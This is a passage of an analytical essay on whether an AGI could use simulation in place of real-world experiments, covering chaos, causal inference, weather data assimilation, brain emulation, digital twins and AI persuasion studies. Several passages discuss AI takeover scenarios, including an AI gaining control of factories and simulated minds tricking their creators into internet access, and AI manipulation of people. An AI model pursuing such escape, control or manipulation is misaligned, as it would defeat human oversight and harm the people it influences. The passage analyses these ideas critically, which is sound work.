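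Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. Its network for 24-hour steps made forecasts that stayed useful for 9.3 days, but it had no butterfly effect. Its network for one-hour steps had something like a butterfly effect, but its forecasts stayed useful for only 2 days. The comparison is imperfect because the one-hour network must reuse its own output 24 times as often, so its errors have more chances to accumulate.

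An AGI could therefore forecast weather well with a learned model and still be wrong about how far ahead forecasting is possible. For now, the fixed limit matters less than errors in the starting data. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect will become the main source of error, on average, only when those starting errors fall to about a tenth of today's. Before then, an AGI with much better instruments could extend forecasts by several days, though each improvement would add less than the last.

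### Forecasting probabilities

Chaos makes it impossible to say far in advance whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next June, but a forecaster can still estimate how often it rains there in June. Heninger and Johnson accept that people can reliably predict the statistics of simple chaotic systems, and that a superintelligence might do so better.

Many engineering and medical questions concern statistics of this kind. If two simulations of a protein start with slightly different atomic positions, their atoms soon move in completely different ways. But a chemist who wants to know how strongly a drug binds to the protein needs an average over many such motions, so running many simulations at once is useful even if none of them matches the path of a real molecule.

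Weather forecasters use ensembles in a similar way. They change the starting state from run to run and often also vary the formulas for small-scale processes. If it rains in 40 of 50 runs, they can put the chance of rain at about 80 per cent. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that ensembles keep some skill for about 23 days, longer than a single forecast does, because averaging removes some of the random error.

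An ensemble's probabilities are reliable only if its runs spread apart as fast as real errors grow. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) compared four AI ensembles with a physics-based one, using five-day forecasts from a single date. The AI ensembles spread realistically over distances of thousands of kilometres but reproduced the fast early growth of small errors poorly. An AGI that relied on such ensembles could be too confident about local storms.

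The statistics of some systems are also hard to predict. According to Heninger and Johnson, a chaotic system may have several lasting patterns of behaviour, and its starting state determines which one it follows. The probabilities of different outcomes may also change chaotically. In those cases, a long record of the past or a large ensemble can give the wrong probabilities.

### Steering a chaotic system

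A controller doesn't need a long forecast if it can keep measuring and correcting. Suppose a machine can measure the pinball's position to within a hundredth of a millimetre after every bounce and push it back on course. The error grows to a twentieth of a millimetre by the next bounce, when the machine corrects it again. Without corrections, the error would reach a centimetre in about four bounces.

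The physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed in 1990 that very small corrections can keep a chaotic system in a regular cycle. Such a system usually has many of these cycles, and it could follow any of them forever if nothing disturbed it. Their method is to wait until the system comes close to one, slightly change an adjustable setting to bring it closer, and repeat the correction whenever it starts to drift away.

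A simple model of an insect population shows how this works. Let x be this year's population as a fraction of the largest possible one, and suppose next year's will be

3.9 × x × (1 − x).

If x is exactly 0.7436, it stays there. Near that value, any difference almost doubles each year and changes sign, so a population that is 0.001 too high this year will be 0.0019 too low next year. Without correction, the population soon varies chaotically. But raising the growth rate from 3.90 to 3.91 for one year cancels the difference almost exactly. A change of 0.3 per cent is enough because the controller makes it before the error grows.

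Engineers control unstable systems in similar ways. A tokamak is a fusion reactor that holds hot gas in a magnetic field. Its control systems keep the gas in place by quickly adjusting the magnets, although nobody could predict the gas's detailed motion for long. A controller that reacts quickly can work with poor forecasts and weak corrections.

An AGI would have to control a system in real time, though, because each correction depends on a new measurement. It would also need physical access to the system and enough power to affect it. AI Impacts gives the example of seeding clouds to influence the weather, which would require new adjustments every day as errors grew. An AGI could use a simulation to learn how to control a machine, but it would still have to monitor the real machine while controlling it.

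### Whether chaos puts a ceiling on intelligence

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos limits even a superintelligence with unlimited computing power. They reason that no one can measure a system perfectly, so some predictions about chaotic systems are impossible. Some tasks depend on those predictions, and for these tasks extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, and even the best possible performance may not be very good.

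AI Impacts uses three games to illustrate how much a superintelligence could improve on human performance. Most people can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better. Chess programs beat the best human players, so human skill at chess was clearly far from the best possible. In pinball, nobody can plan the next shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns.

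The argument works well against some stories about superintelligence. AI Impacts describes one in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation. This starts a chain of events, too complicated for any human to follow, that ends with the AI in control of factories for molecular machines. To plan this, the AI would have to accurately forecast many chaotic events in a row, which it could not do however intelligent it was.

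Critics of this argument reply that humans face the same limits, yet have built aircraft and travelled to the Moon. People could not have done these things if chaos made planning useless. They succeeded by finding the parts of the world that are predictable, and the critics see no reason to think that humans have already found nearly all of them.

This reply refutes the claim that chaos would keep a superintelligence close to human ability in general. Heninger and Johnson make a narrower claim, that some particular forecasts are impossible, and the reply doesn't refute it. They say that many tasks undoubtedly leave ample room above human performance. AI Impacts also doubts that people helped by narrow AI systems could compete with a superintelligence, because intelligence gives some advantage even when there is chaos.

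The history of weather forecasting is another reason for caution about such ceilings. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an old estimate that forecasting from past weather alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. Learned models now do it with about 40 years' worth. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today, so it doesn't apply to neural networks, which learn general patterns from days that are only partly similar.

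Other critics dispute that limits on prediction imply limits on skill. Expert pinball players catch the ball with a flipper, aim it at a ramp that returns it safely, and repeat the shot for as long as they can, rather than trying to predict a dozen bounces. They can score very high even though the ball's path among the disks is unpredictable. A machine with faster reactions could do even better.

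A planner can often avoid or control the chaotic part of a problem, so the pinball example doesn't show that skill at pinball is tightly limited. How far this is possible depends on the situation, since a ship's captain can sail around a storm that a farmer has to endure. An opponent may also make avoidance harder by acting at random, or by correcting the effects of the planner's actions before they grow.

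An AGI that only gave advice would not need to predict the path of a storm ten years ahead to tell a town how to protect itself from hurricanes. It could recommend stronger buildings, or an end to cheap insurance for houses on the coast. A good adviser would look for plans like these, which work whatever the weather turns out to be.

This is a strong defence of the weak version of the claim, which requires only that an AGI plan better than its rivals. Even where everyone needs a forecast, the AGI might have a useful advantage. If its weather data were ten times more precise than theirs, it could forecast about three days further ahead, which is long enough to move a fleet or evacuate a city.

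The reply is a much weaker defence of the strong version, because a copy of the whole world has to include the weather and can't leave out the parts that are hard to predict. Even if the copy ran ten thousand times faster than the real world, its storms would stop matching the real ones after a few simulated weeks, and then so would the harvests, flights and battles that depend on them.

For the middle version, whether chaos is an obstacle depends on the test that the simulation has to replace. A bridge under a steady load isn't chaotic, and a drug trial measures how often patients recover, which may be predictable even if each patient's illness is not. Chaos prevents a simulation from replacing a test only if the test's result depends on the exact path a chaotic system takes over a period much longer than its Lyapunov time.

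## What data a simulation needs and which facts computation cannot supply

Even where chaos is no obstacle, a simulation needs facts from outside the computer. To simulate the thrown ball, a programmer needs its initial conditions, parameters such as air drag, and the mechanism, meaning the causes that act on the ball. A programmer who doesn't know that spin makes a ball curve will get the wrong landing point even if every number in the program is correct. People can also hide the facts a simulation needs, as a baseball pitcher hides his grip so that the batter can't tell which pitch is coming.

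The fourth premise of the argument covers only the initial conditions and the parameters. Mechanisms and hidden facts are often harder to obtain.

### Lee's argument

Timothy Lee of Understanding AI argues that a simulator needs real-world data first. He imagines China's leader, Xi Jinping, asking an AI for the best strategy for invading Taiwan. Simulating millions of soldiers and civilians would take too much computation, but Lee thinks information would be a problem as well. The AI would need to know where Taiwan's troops are, whether Taiwan or its allies have secret weapons, how good morale is on each side, and whether the American public would favour intervention, and it can't deduce these facts from first principles. China also can't hold practice invasions to correct the simulator, the way Waymo could correct its own against millions of miles of real driving.

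An AGI could fill some of these gaps from existing data, such as satellite photographs of barracks and ports. But no amount of computation can reveal some hidden facts. For example, suppose a commander will send 1 for "advance" or 0 for "wait". He and his troops secretly share the result of a fair coin toss, and he switches the digit if the coin landed heads. An eavesdropper who picks up a 1 knows that the order was either "advance" with tails or "wait" with heads. Since a 1 is equally likely whichever order the commander gives, the eavesdropper has learned nothing about the order.

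This method is called a one-time pad, and it works for messages of any length if the secret key is random, never reused and at least as long as the message. Most other encryption is weaker, because a large enough computer could try every key until one gave a readable message. An AGI could still steal the key to a one-time pad or bribe someone who has it, but then it would be collecting new information.

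Hidden facts are also a problem for the weak version of the claim. Taiwan's generals know where their own troops are, and an AGI without that information could reason better than they do and still have a worse model of the battle.

In Lee's rocket example, engineers have to know how rockets fail before they can decide what a simulator may leave out. Lee mentions sloshing fuel, a part that isn't rated for extreme temperatures, and a step missing from the launch checklist. A simulator that assumes the rocket was built correctly won't reveal the last two.

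SpaceX lost its third rocket, in August 2008, to a problem of this kind. The first stage's new engine kept pushing slightly after it shut down, so the first stage ran into the second just after they separated. Ground tests had not revealed the leftover thrust because air pressure at sea level masked it. SpaceX lengthened the wait before separation, and its next rocket reached orbit eight weeks later.

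The engineers learned about the problem from a flight, as Lee would expect. But leftover thrust follows known physics, so an AGI that considered what the engine would do in the seconds after shutdown could have investigated it before the flight.

### Two explanations for the same data

Further reasoning about existing data may not reveal an unknown mechanism. Suppose doctors measure a protein in the blood of 1,000 people and record who develops a certain disease in the next five years.

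| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| High protein | 400 | 100 |
| Low protein | 100 | 400 |

Suppose an AGI has to predict whether a drug that lowers a protein would prevent a disease linked to it. One possible explanation for the link is that the protein causes the disease. Under this explanation, half of the people have high levels of the protein for unrelated reasons, and 80 per cent of them develop the disease, compared with 20 per cent of the others.

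Another explanation is that an unmeasured gene causes both the high protein and the disease. Half of the people carry the gene, and only they have high protein. The disease develops in 80 per cent of carriers and 20 per cent of the others, but the protein has no effect on it.

Both explanations predict exactly the numbers in the table. Suppose everyone takes the drug, so that everyone's protein is low. If the protein causes the disease, only 200 people will develop it. If the gene causes it, 500 people will still develop it, because the drug doesn't change anyone's genes.

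Data on more people would not help. Evidence changes the odds between two explanations by the ratio of the probabilities they give it. Here both explanations give every possible patient the same probability, so the ratio is 1, and the odds after a million patients are the same as at the start. A trial can separate them easily. If 40 people take the drug and eight develop the disease, the ratio is

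(0.2⁸ × 0.8³²) / 0.5⁴⁰ ≈ 2,200

in favour of the protein. The trial would take five years, however fast the AGI could think.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that the problem is general. For every causal model of the kind they study, another model predicts the same observations but a different result for some intervention (a change imposed from outside). They note that no amount of computation or further observation can determine which model is right.

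They also give an invented example in which a wrong guess would kill people. Doctors prescribe a drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure, and in this population only people with a natural resistance to the disease have high blood pressure. Of the patients who take the drug, 74 per cent survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who don't. But the drug helps only resistant patients and harms everyone else. If all patients took it, 25 per cent would survive, compared with 40 per cent if nobody did.

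The theorem applies to someone who has only the observations, so it doesn't make experiments necessary for every causal question. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that extra assumptions about the causes often make the question answerable. Someone who already knows the mechanism, as in Newtonian mechanics, can simulate the intervention.

Sometimes a natural experiment has already produced the needed data. People with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, so drug companies hoped that raising it would protect patients. In 2012 Benjamin Voight and colleagues found that people who had inherited a gene variant that raises HDL but has little effect on other known risk factors had about as many heart attacks as everyone else. Parents pass on such variants more or less at random, so the comparison worked much like a randomized trial. An AGI could search existing medical records for many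 more natural experiments, but it would need to know enough biology to judge whether a variant had other effects.

### How weather centres estimate the present

For the current state of a system, the best working answer is data assimilation, which weather centres use to combine a model with observations. Suppose the last forecast gives a town's temperature now as 14 degrees, with a typical error of 2 degrees, while a thermometer there reads 17, with a typical error of 1 degree. If the two errors are independent, the best estimate weights each number by one divided by the square of its error:

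(14/4 + 17/1) / (1/4 + 1/1) = 16.4 degrees.

The typical error of this estimate is about 0.9 degrees, smaller than that of either source.

ECMWF, the European weather centre, does something similar for the whole globe. Its program searches for a starting state that makes the model's forecast match all the measurements made over several hours as closely as possible. It gives more weight to reliable measurements and penalises starting states that differ greatly from the previous forecast.

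A weather model can estimate much of what nobody measured. According to Isaksen (2013), ECMWF used 11 to 13 million observations twice a day to correct 80 million variables, so the unknowns outnumbered the measurements by at least six to one. The model could estimate the rest because physical laws relate the air in each place to the air around it and to the air there an hour earlier. This is evidence for the proponents of simulation, since computation replaces many measurements here.

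The remaining measurements still require a huge observing network. *From space to forecast*, by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, reports that ECMWF receives about 800 million observations a day and makes 60 million of them available to its forecasting system, most from about 90 satellite instruments. Satellites measure radiation, from which scientists infer the temperature and humidity of the air below. Measurements from balloons, aircraft, ships and weather stations reveal errors in the satellite data.

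If ECMWF stopped adding new observations to its models, its forecasts would soon be little better than guesses based on the local climate. Modigliani and colleagues note that weather models still need more information about wind. The European Space Agency's Aeolus satellite measured winds with a laser for about four years, and its data proved valuable. The agency selected the mission in 1999 but did not launch it until 2018.

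AI has made data assimilation much faster without removing the need for measurements. *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that turns about ten million measurements from a 24-hour period into an estimate of the global atmosphere. It takes less than a second on one chip, while ECMWF needs about an hour on 1,800 computers to prepare the starting states for its ensemble. Forecasts that start from the network's estimate lose less than a day of useful range. Gupta and colleagues found that most of this loss came from errors in the estimate, and these errors were up to twice as large as ECMWF's in the upper atmosphere.

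Most AI weather models, like AIFS, still start from a state prepared by conventional data assimilation, according to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026). Newer systems forecast directly from raw observations. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) divides the uncertainty of such a forecast into two parts. Better models or more training data can reduce one part, but the other comes from the observing system, and reducing it requires new or better-placed instruments.

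Weather is also an unusually favourable case for simulation because forecasters know the main physical laws, countries share their measurements, and nobody can hide the conditions being measured. No comparable network measures the proteins in people's cells or the morale of an army.

### The case that existing data are enough

Yudkowsky thinks people greatly underestimate how much information their data already contain. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, the average person is as smart as someone with an IQ of 140 today. One night the stars begin to flicker in code at one bit per second, and they stop after 4,194,304 bits, or about a month and a half. The message is a picture from another universe, and another picture follows every ten years. Scientists work out much of that universe's physics from the first few pictures.

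People eventually conclude that their world is a simulation on a computer in the other universe. They trick the senders into giving them internet access, solve the senders' version of the protein folding problem and have laboratories make molecules that assemble into tiny machines. The senders' time runs so slowly that all this takes three days for them. The senders are meant to represent humanity, and the simulated people an AGI.

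Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might not think the theory the most likely explanation.

The mathematics gives this view some support. As Yudkowsky says, each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, so twenty bits can single out one hypothesis from about a million. A photograph contains millions of bits. His ideal reasoner would consider every computer program that could have produced the data and give more weight to shorter ones. That would take infinite computing power, but he argues that human science is so far below this ideal that an AI could do vastly better and still fall short of it.

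*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that computation can create information that a reasoner with limited computing power can learn from, even though in classical information theory, processing data can't add information to it. The rules of chess, for example, already determine which moves are best, but a player can't use that information until someone has done the calculations.

But the story also shows the limits of thought. After years of work on the first picture, the world's best minds still can't decide between two rival theories. The first 128 bits of the second picture, just over two minutes of new data, are decisive evidence against one of them. After the third picture, people have to make a major change to the laws of motion they had worked out. Yudkowsky accepts that a bit provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

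### When thinking can replace a measurement

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied that a video of falling apples does not contain the data needed for a theory of gravity. Two apples of 100 grams each, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons. If nothing else acted on them, each would move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because he did not divide the force by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls in 1798, but he needed a ball weighing about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

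The video would also fit many other explanations, such as a camera in an accelerating spaceship or an animated apple. titotal illustrated his article with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics made without using Newton's law of gravity or Einstein's theory.

Yudkowsky claims only that general relativity would be on the superintelligence's list, which is more plausible than titotal allows. The spaceship example supports his claim, because Einstein started from the idea that an apple falls the same way on Earth as in an accelerating spaceship. But to run a simulation, an AGI would have to choose a law and put numbers into it. If it had a thousand possible laws and no evidence to choose between them, it could have a thousand different forecasts.

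*If Anyone Builds It* uses Einstein more convincingly, to argue that old data are sometimes enough. By its account, general relativity was not tested on new data for eight years, until astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during the 1919 eclipse and found that the Sun bent their light as predicted. The delay did not slow science, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. Scientists gave this less credit because the data were older than the theory. A reasoner that could trust itself not to fit theories to known results would not need to discount old data.

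The eight years must be counted from 1911, when Einstein predicted half the correct bending of light. He doubled the figure in 1915 as he completed the theory, before anyone had successfully measured the effect, so he corrected the forecast by careful thought, without a new experiment. But he could check the theory against Mercury's orbit only because astronomers had tracked the planet through telescopes for well over a century. Its orbit differed from what Newton's theory predicted by about a hundredth of a degree per century. Old data can settle a question between rival theories if someone has already measured something they disagree on, precisely enough to show the difference.

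If nobody has measured something the simulation needs, a quick new measurement may be enough. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that a civilisation with satellites could test Einstein's theory in less than a day by comparing clocks. Clocks on GPS satellites gain about 38 millionths of a second per day on clocks on the ground, which atomic clocks can easily detect. The book also says that the satellites' designers prepared for Einstein being right or wrong, so they did not have to settle the question before launch. An AGI could do the same whenever one design can cope with every remaining possibility.

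Current AI models can find real structure in existing data. ObsCast, for example, forecasts regional weather in fine detail from observations alone and, unlike AIFS, needs no physics-based model at any stage. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) presents ObsCast as evidence that machine learning can discover how weather behaves without being given equations.

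But a model can also fail to learn a law that its data follow. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) trained a neural network on planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions accurately. Newton had used such orbits to help find his law of gravity. After further training to predict the force on each planet, the network gave answers that implied a nonsensical law, which changed with the portion of data used. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that this happened even with training data of 20 billion tokens, the small units into which such networks divide their input.

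The orbit network's failure came from the network rather than the data. In 2022 Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravitation from 30 years of solar-system data, using a network with his laws of motion built in and a program that searched for simple formulas. A more capable AI could therefore learn much more from existing records than the orbit network did, as Yudkowsky expects. The failure matters for simulation because a network that has learned only the patterns of familiar orbits may be wrong about a planet with a different mass.

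Some questions require an intervention because rival explanations predict the same passive observations. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, studied image-recognition networks trained on 60,000 pictures of digits, in which ink colour was also a clue to the answer. The networks made no mistakes on new pictures of the same kind, so their scores could not show whether they were using shape or colour. When the researchers edited individual digits, the networks' answers differed from the answer based on shape 26 per cent of the time.

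An AGI could keep the number of interventions small by choosing them well. Khanzadeh and colleagues always picked an edit for which the remaining explanations predicted different results, then discarded those that were wrong. On average, 13.6 edits per picture were enough to guarantee, within a small tolerance, how a network would respond to every other edit they allowed. The guarantee holds only if the true explanation is among the initial candidates. When every candidate shared the same false assumption, some guarantees were invalid with no sign of a problem, but 20 extra random tests exposed 69 per cent of them.

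## Predicting what one person will do

The sixth premise is that a simulation can cover people wherever their choices affect the outcome. "Predicting a person" can mean several things. If a fielder is waiting under the thrown ball, a forecaster might predict whether he will dive left for this ball, how likely he is to catch a ball like it, or how many catches a hundred fielders would make on average.

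Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others. If a man tosses a coin every morning to choose between tea and coffee, you can know the odds exactly without knowing what he will drink tomorrow. An AGI could try to predict a person by copying his brain or by learning from records of what people do.

### Copying the brain

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the causal processes inside a brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) contrasts it with a model that reproduces only the brain's outputs, such as a language model trained on someone's diary. The language model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none.

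To build an emulation, researchers would record neural activity while the brain is alive. After death they would preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with electron microscopes to trace the connections between neurons. They would then fit a model to both sets of data and test whether it predicts recordings they had held back, reproduces behaviour and responds correctly to deliberate disturbances.

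Nobody can yet make these measurements on a whole human brain. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and no method has recorded individual spikes from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have scanned in enough detail to show its connections is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. They have fully checked the tracing of 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

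A scan of an entire human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two trillion gigabytes. Tracing one neuron in a young zebrafish costs about $100, and at that price, tracing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. An AGI might reduce the cost greatly, since better microscopes and AI have already lowered the cost per neuron from an estimated $16,500 for the first map of a worm's nervous system.

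A harder problem for prediction is that the scan destroys the brain. An AGI couldn't use it to forecast a general's future decisions, because he would have to be dead before his brain was scanned. Scanners that leave the brain intact can't distinguish single neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect physical constraints to make recording every neuron in a living mammal's brain extremely hard for the foreseeable future.

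Brain copying has made progress in small animals. Models of the worm *C. elegans* now reproduce some of its basic behaviours, and models of the whole fruit fly brain have predicted how its circuits respond during feeding and grooming. But researchers have to test these predictions on different flies from the one they scanned, so a correct prediction shows only that the model captures what flies have in common.

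### Whether a perfect copy would stay in step

Even a perfect copy might soon behave differently from the original. AI Impacts estimates that the Lyapunov time of chaotic activity in neurons is typically less than a second. It concludes that where a brain behaves chaotically, the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching it within about a second.

That limit may be slightly too strict, because an error grows only 2.7-fold in one Lyapunov time. If that time were half a second, an error of one part in a million would take about seven seconds to grow to full size. But random molecular motion would keep adding new errors, and a few more seconds would not help forecast how someone will vote next week.

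Experiments on rats support the idea that brains amplify tiny disturbances. *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (London, Roth and colleagues, 2010) found that, in the area of cortex that handles touch from the whiskers, one extra spike in one neuron causes about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it connects to. If each of those had the same effect, the next stage would add 784 spikes and the one after that nearly 22,000. Other neurons damp the activity before it grows out of control, but the pattern of firing still changes.

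The same study supports the main reply, that behaviour can be stable even when neural detail is unstable. London and colleagues calculated that this amplification produces noise that carries no information, so the cortex could hardly compute reliably if it depended on the exact timing of ordinary spikes. They concluded that it probably relies on firing rates (the number of spikes over a period), which can be steady even if nobody can predict the individual spikes.

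The Japanese research institute RIKEN (2024) describes a model network that works this way. Its neurons fired chaotically from moment to moment, but over time the frequency of their firing gave the correct probabilities for an object's location. Real neurons can be more orderly. *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues, 2015) reports that when mice touched objects with their whiskers, the neurons' responses varied less than random firing would, and often as little as is theoretically possible.

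*A week in the life of the human brain* (Wang) reports recordings from inside the brains of 20 patients over 3 to 12 days. Their brain networks settled into stable states that predicted what they were doing, such as socialising or sleeping. When their behaviour changed, the networks went through bursts of rapid, chaotic activity. A forecaster with such recordings might therefore know that someone was in a conversation, but not what they would do when it ended.

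Averaging doesn't remove every small disturbance, either. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* cites experiments in which rodents noticed when researchers stimulated a single neuron. The stimulus was a rapid series of spikes, so the result doesn't show that one stray spike can change what an animal does.

Noise is most likely to matter in close decisions. A man who likes tea and coffee equally might choose differently if a few neurons fired differently, but that would not make a lifelong teetotaller order whisky. Chaos therefore rules out a copy that predicts everything a person does, but it doesn't make people unpredictable in general. AI Impacts itself accepts that some behaviour is clearly predictable some of the time.

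### Learning from records of behaviour

In the Fragile Families Challenge, Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested how well records can predict the course of a life. They gave research teams data from a survey that followed American children and their families from birth, and asked the teams to predict withheld outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and whether the family had lost its home. The organisers reported in 2020 that even the best predictions were not very accurate and only slightly better than those of a simple statistical model.

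Interviews with some of the families, published by Ian Lundberg and colleagues in 2024, helped to explain why. Some important events happened after the last survey, and the survey had missed other causes or measured them poorly. The algorithms also had too few families to learn from. An AGI might learn more from the same families, but it could not know about an accident that had not yet happened.

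Survey answers are easier to predict. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI system interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They gave the transcripts to a language model, told it to imitate each person, and compared its answers with the person's own answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

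The first version of the study reported an accuracy of 85 per cent, which is easy to misread. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was a normalised accuracy, meaning the model's raw accuracy divided by the rate at which people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Suppose a woman answers 100 questions and gives the same answer to 80 of them two weeks later. If the model matches 68 of her original answers, its raw accuracy is 68 per cent and its normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 85 per cent.

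A later version of the study used Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and gave the raw figures.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers that matched the person's own |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

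The best of these predictions has a normalised accuracy of about 92 per cent. But giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75 per cent on the same scale, so easy questions account for much of the apparent success. Park and colleagues raised raw accuracy to 75.2 per cent with a smaller model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions.

A forecaster can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose a man answers yes nine times out of ten, at random. Two of his answers will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a forecaster who always predicts yes will be right 90 per cent of the time. A model that knew everyone's exact odds could therefore score above 79.5 per cent, although it still could not predict when this man would answer no.

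The interviews did not help the model predict what people did with real money. Participants played five games in which they decided, for instance, how much to share with another player or contribute to a common fund. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 when it had only demographic details and 0.29 when it had the interviews and survey answers. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, while people's own choices differed by 0.21 between sessions. These results are more relevant to the sixth premise than the survey results are, because a plan depends on what people do as well as what they say.

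### Digital twins and Centaur

Researchers use the term "digital twin" for a model that imitates one real person. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) provides data for building these models, with answers from over 2,000 people to more than 500 questions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and compared them with their twins on 164 outcomes, such as their willingness to share a news article.

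The twins had an average accuracy of 0.748, where 1 is perfect. Random answers scored 0.629, and a model with no information about the person scored 0.734. The correlation between people and their twins averaged only 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so a twin's answers would account for about 4 per cent (0.20 squared) of the variation among people.

Accuracy and correlation can differ because accuracy measures how close the twins' answers are to people's real answers, while correlation measures whether the twins reproduce the differences between people. If two people rate their lack of control over their lives as 2 and 4 out of 7, a model that predicts 3 for both is wrong by one point each time, and so is a model that predicts 3 and 5. Only the second model's predictions show which person feels less in control.

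The earlier study looked more successful partly because of how it measured correlation. According to Peng and colleagues, it compared each person's answers with the model's across many questions, so a model could score well by predicting the answers most people give. Peng and colleagues instead compared the model's answers with those of many people on the same question, as a forecaster must do to predict who will vote for a candidate or buy a product.

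Most of the twins ran on GPT-4.1, an older model. Newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better, and the highest correlation from any method was 0.232. The models may be only part of the reason. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) points out that people's answers are noisy and depend on context, which limits how closely any twin can match them.

Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025, is a language model trained on more than ten million choices from psychology experiments. It usually predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' specialised models did. But its input included each participant's earlier choices in the same experiment, which makes the task easier than predicting someone in a new situation. Critics such as the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers objected that good predictions did not show that Centaur worked like a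 human mind, since it could recall far longer strings of digits than people can.

When Peng and colleagues used Centaur to build their twins, it did worse than GPT. They suggest that Centaur's older base model or the unfamiliar format of their questions may explain this. The result is still a reason for caution about the middle version of the claim, since an AGI would often need to predict people in situations unlike those in its data.

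### Why averages are easier

Suppose each of 1,000 people has a 30 per cent chance of giving to a charity. Nobody can say who will give, but the number of donors will usually be within 30 of 300. If a new appeal raises everyone's chance to 36 per cent, about 60 more people will give. Even a forecaster who knew these chances exactly could do no better than predict that any one person won't give, and would be wrong 36 per cent of the time.

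Averages are easier to predict because people's random differences largely cancel out, but errors shared by all the simulated people remain. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by about a third of the normal spread among people. They estimated that surveying ten people would give an average about as accurate.

Comparing two groups can remove an error that affects both equally. If a model overestimates people's chance of giving by ten percentage points under both the old appeal and the new one, it will still get the difference between the appeals right. A model can therefore predict an average treatment effect, the average change that an intervention causes, even if it is wrong about every individual.

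Park and colleagues tested this by repeating five published experiments with both their participants and the simulations. The simulated effect sizes correlated with the real ones at 0.92, but were typically about five times too large. Five experiments are too few to settle how well the method works. If the result holds more widely, an AGI could use such simulations to choose the most effective of several messages, but not to forecast how many people would respond.

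Models can also predict how groups differ without data on any individual. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a model that correctly predicted the direction of group differences 84.3 per cent of the time. A model that always predicted no difference would score 50 per cent, and a statistical model based on demographics scored 76.8 per cent. The test used types of survey that the model had seen in training. On new questions, the model's forecasts put 4.7 per cent of answers in the wrong category, compared with 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5.

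### Persuasion without prediction

One way to manipulate someone would be to try thousands of messages on a copy of his brain and send him the one that worked best. AI Impacts notes that this is impossible if brain emulation is impossible. Heninger and Johnson add that unpredictable people would be harder to control precisely over a long period.

But an AI can persuade people without having a copy of them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in the United Kingdom to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a conversation about something else. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points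 more than the debaters did.

The AI systems were talking to strangers, and their instructions were to persuade by giving information. Their advantage seems to have come mainly from how much they said, although they could also respond to what each person wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

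In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional fundraisers. So an AI can influence behaviour without knowing in advance what a particular person will do. The experiments don't show how much more persuasive it would be with a detailed model of each person.

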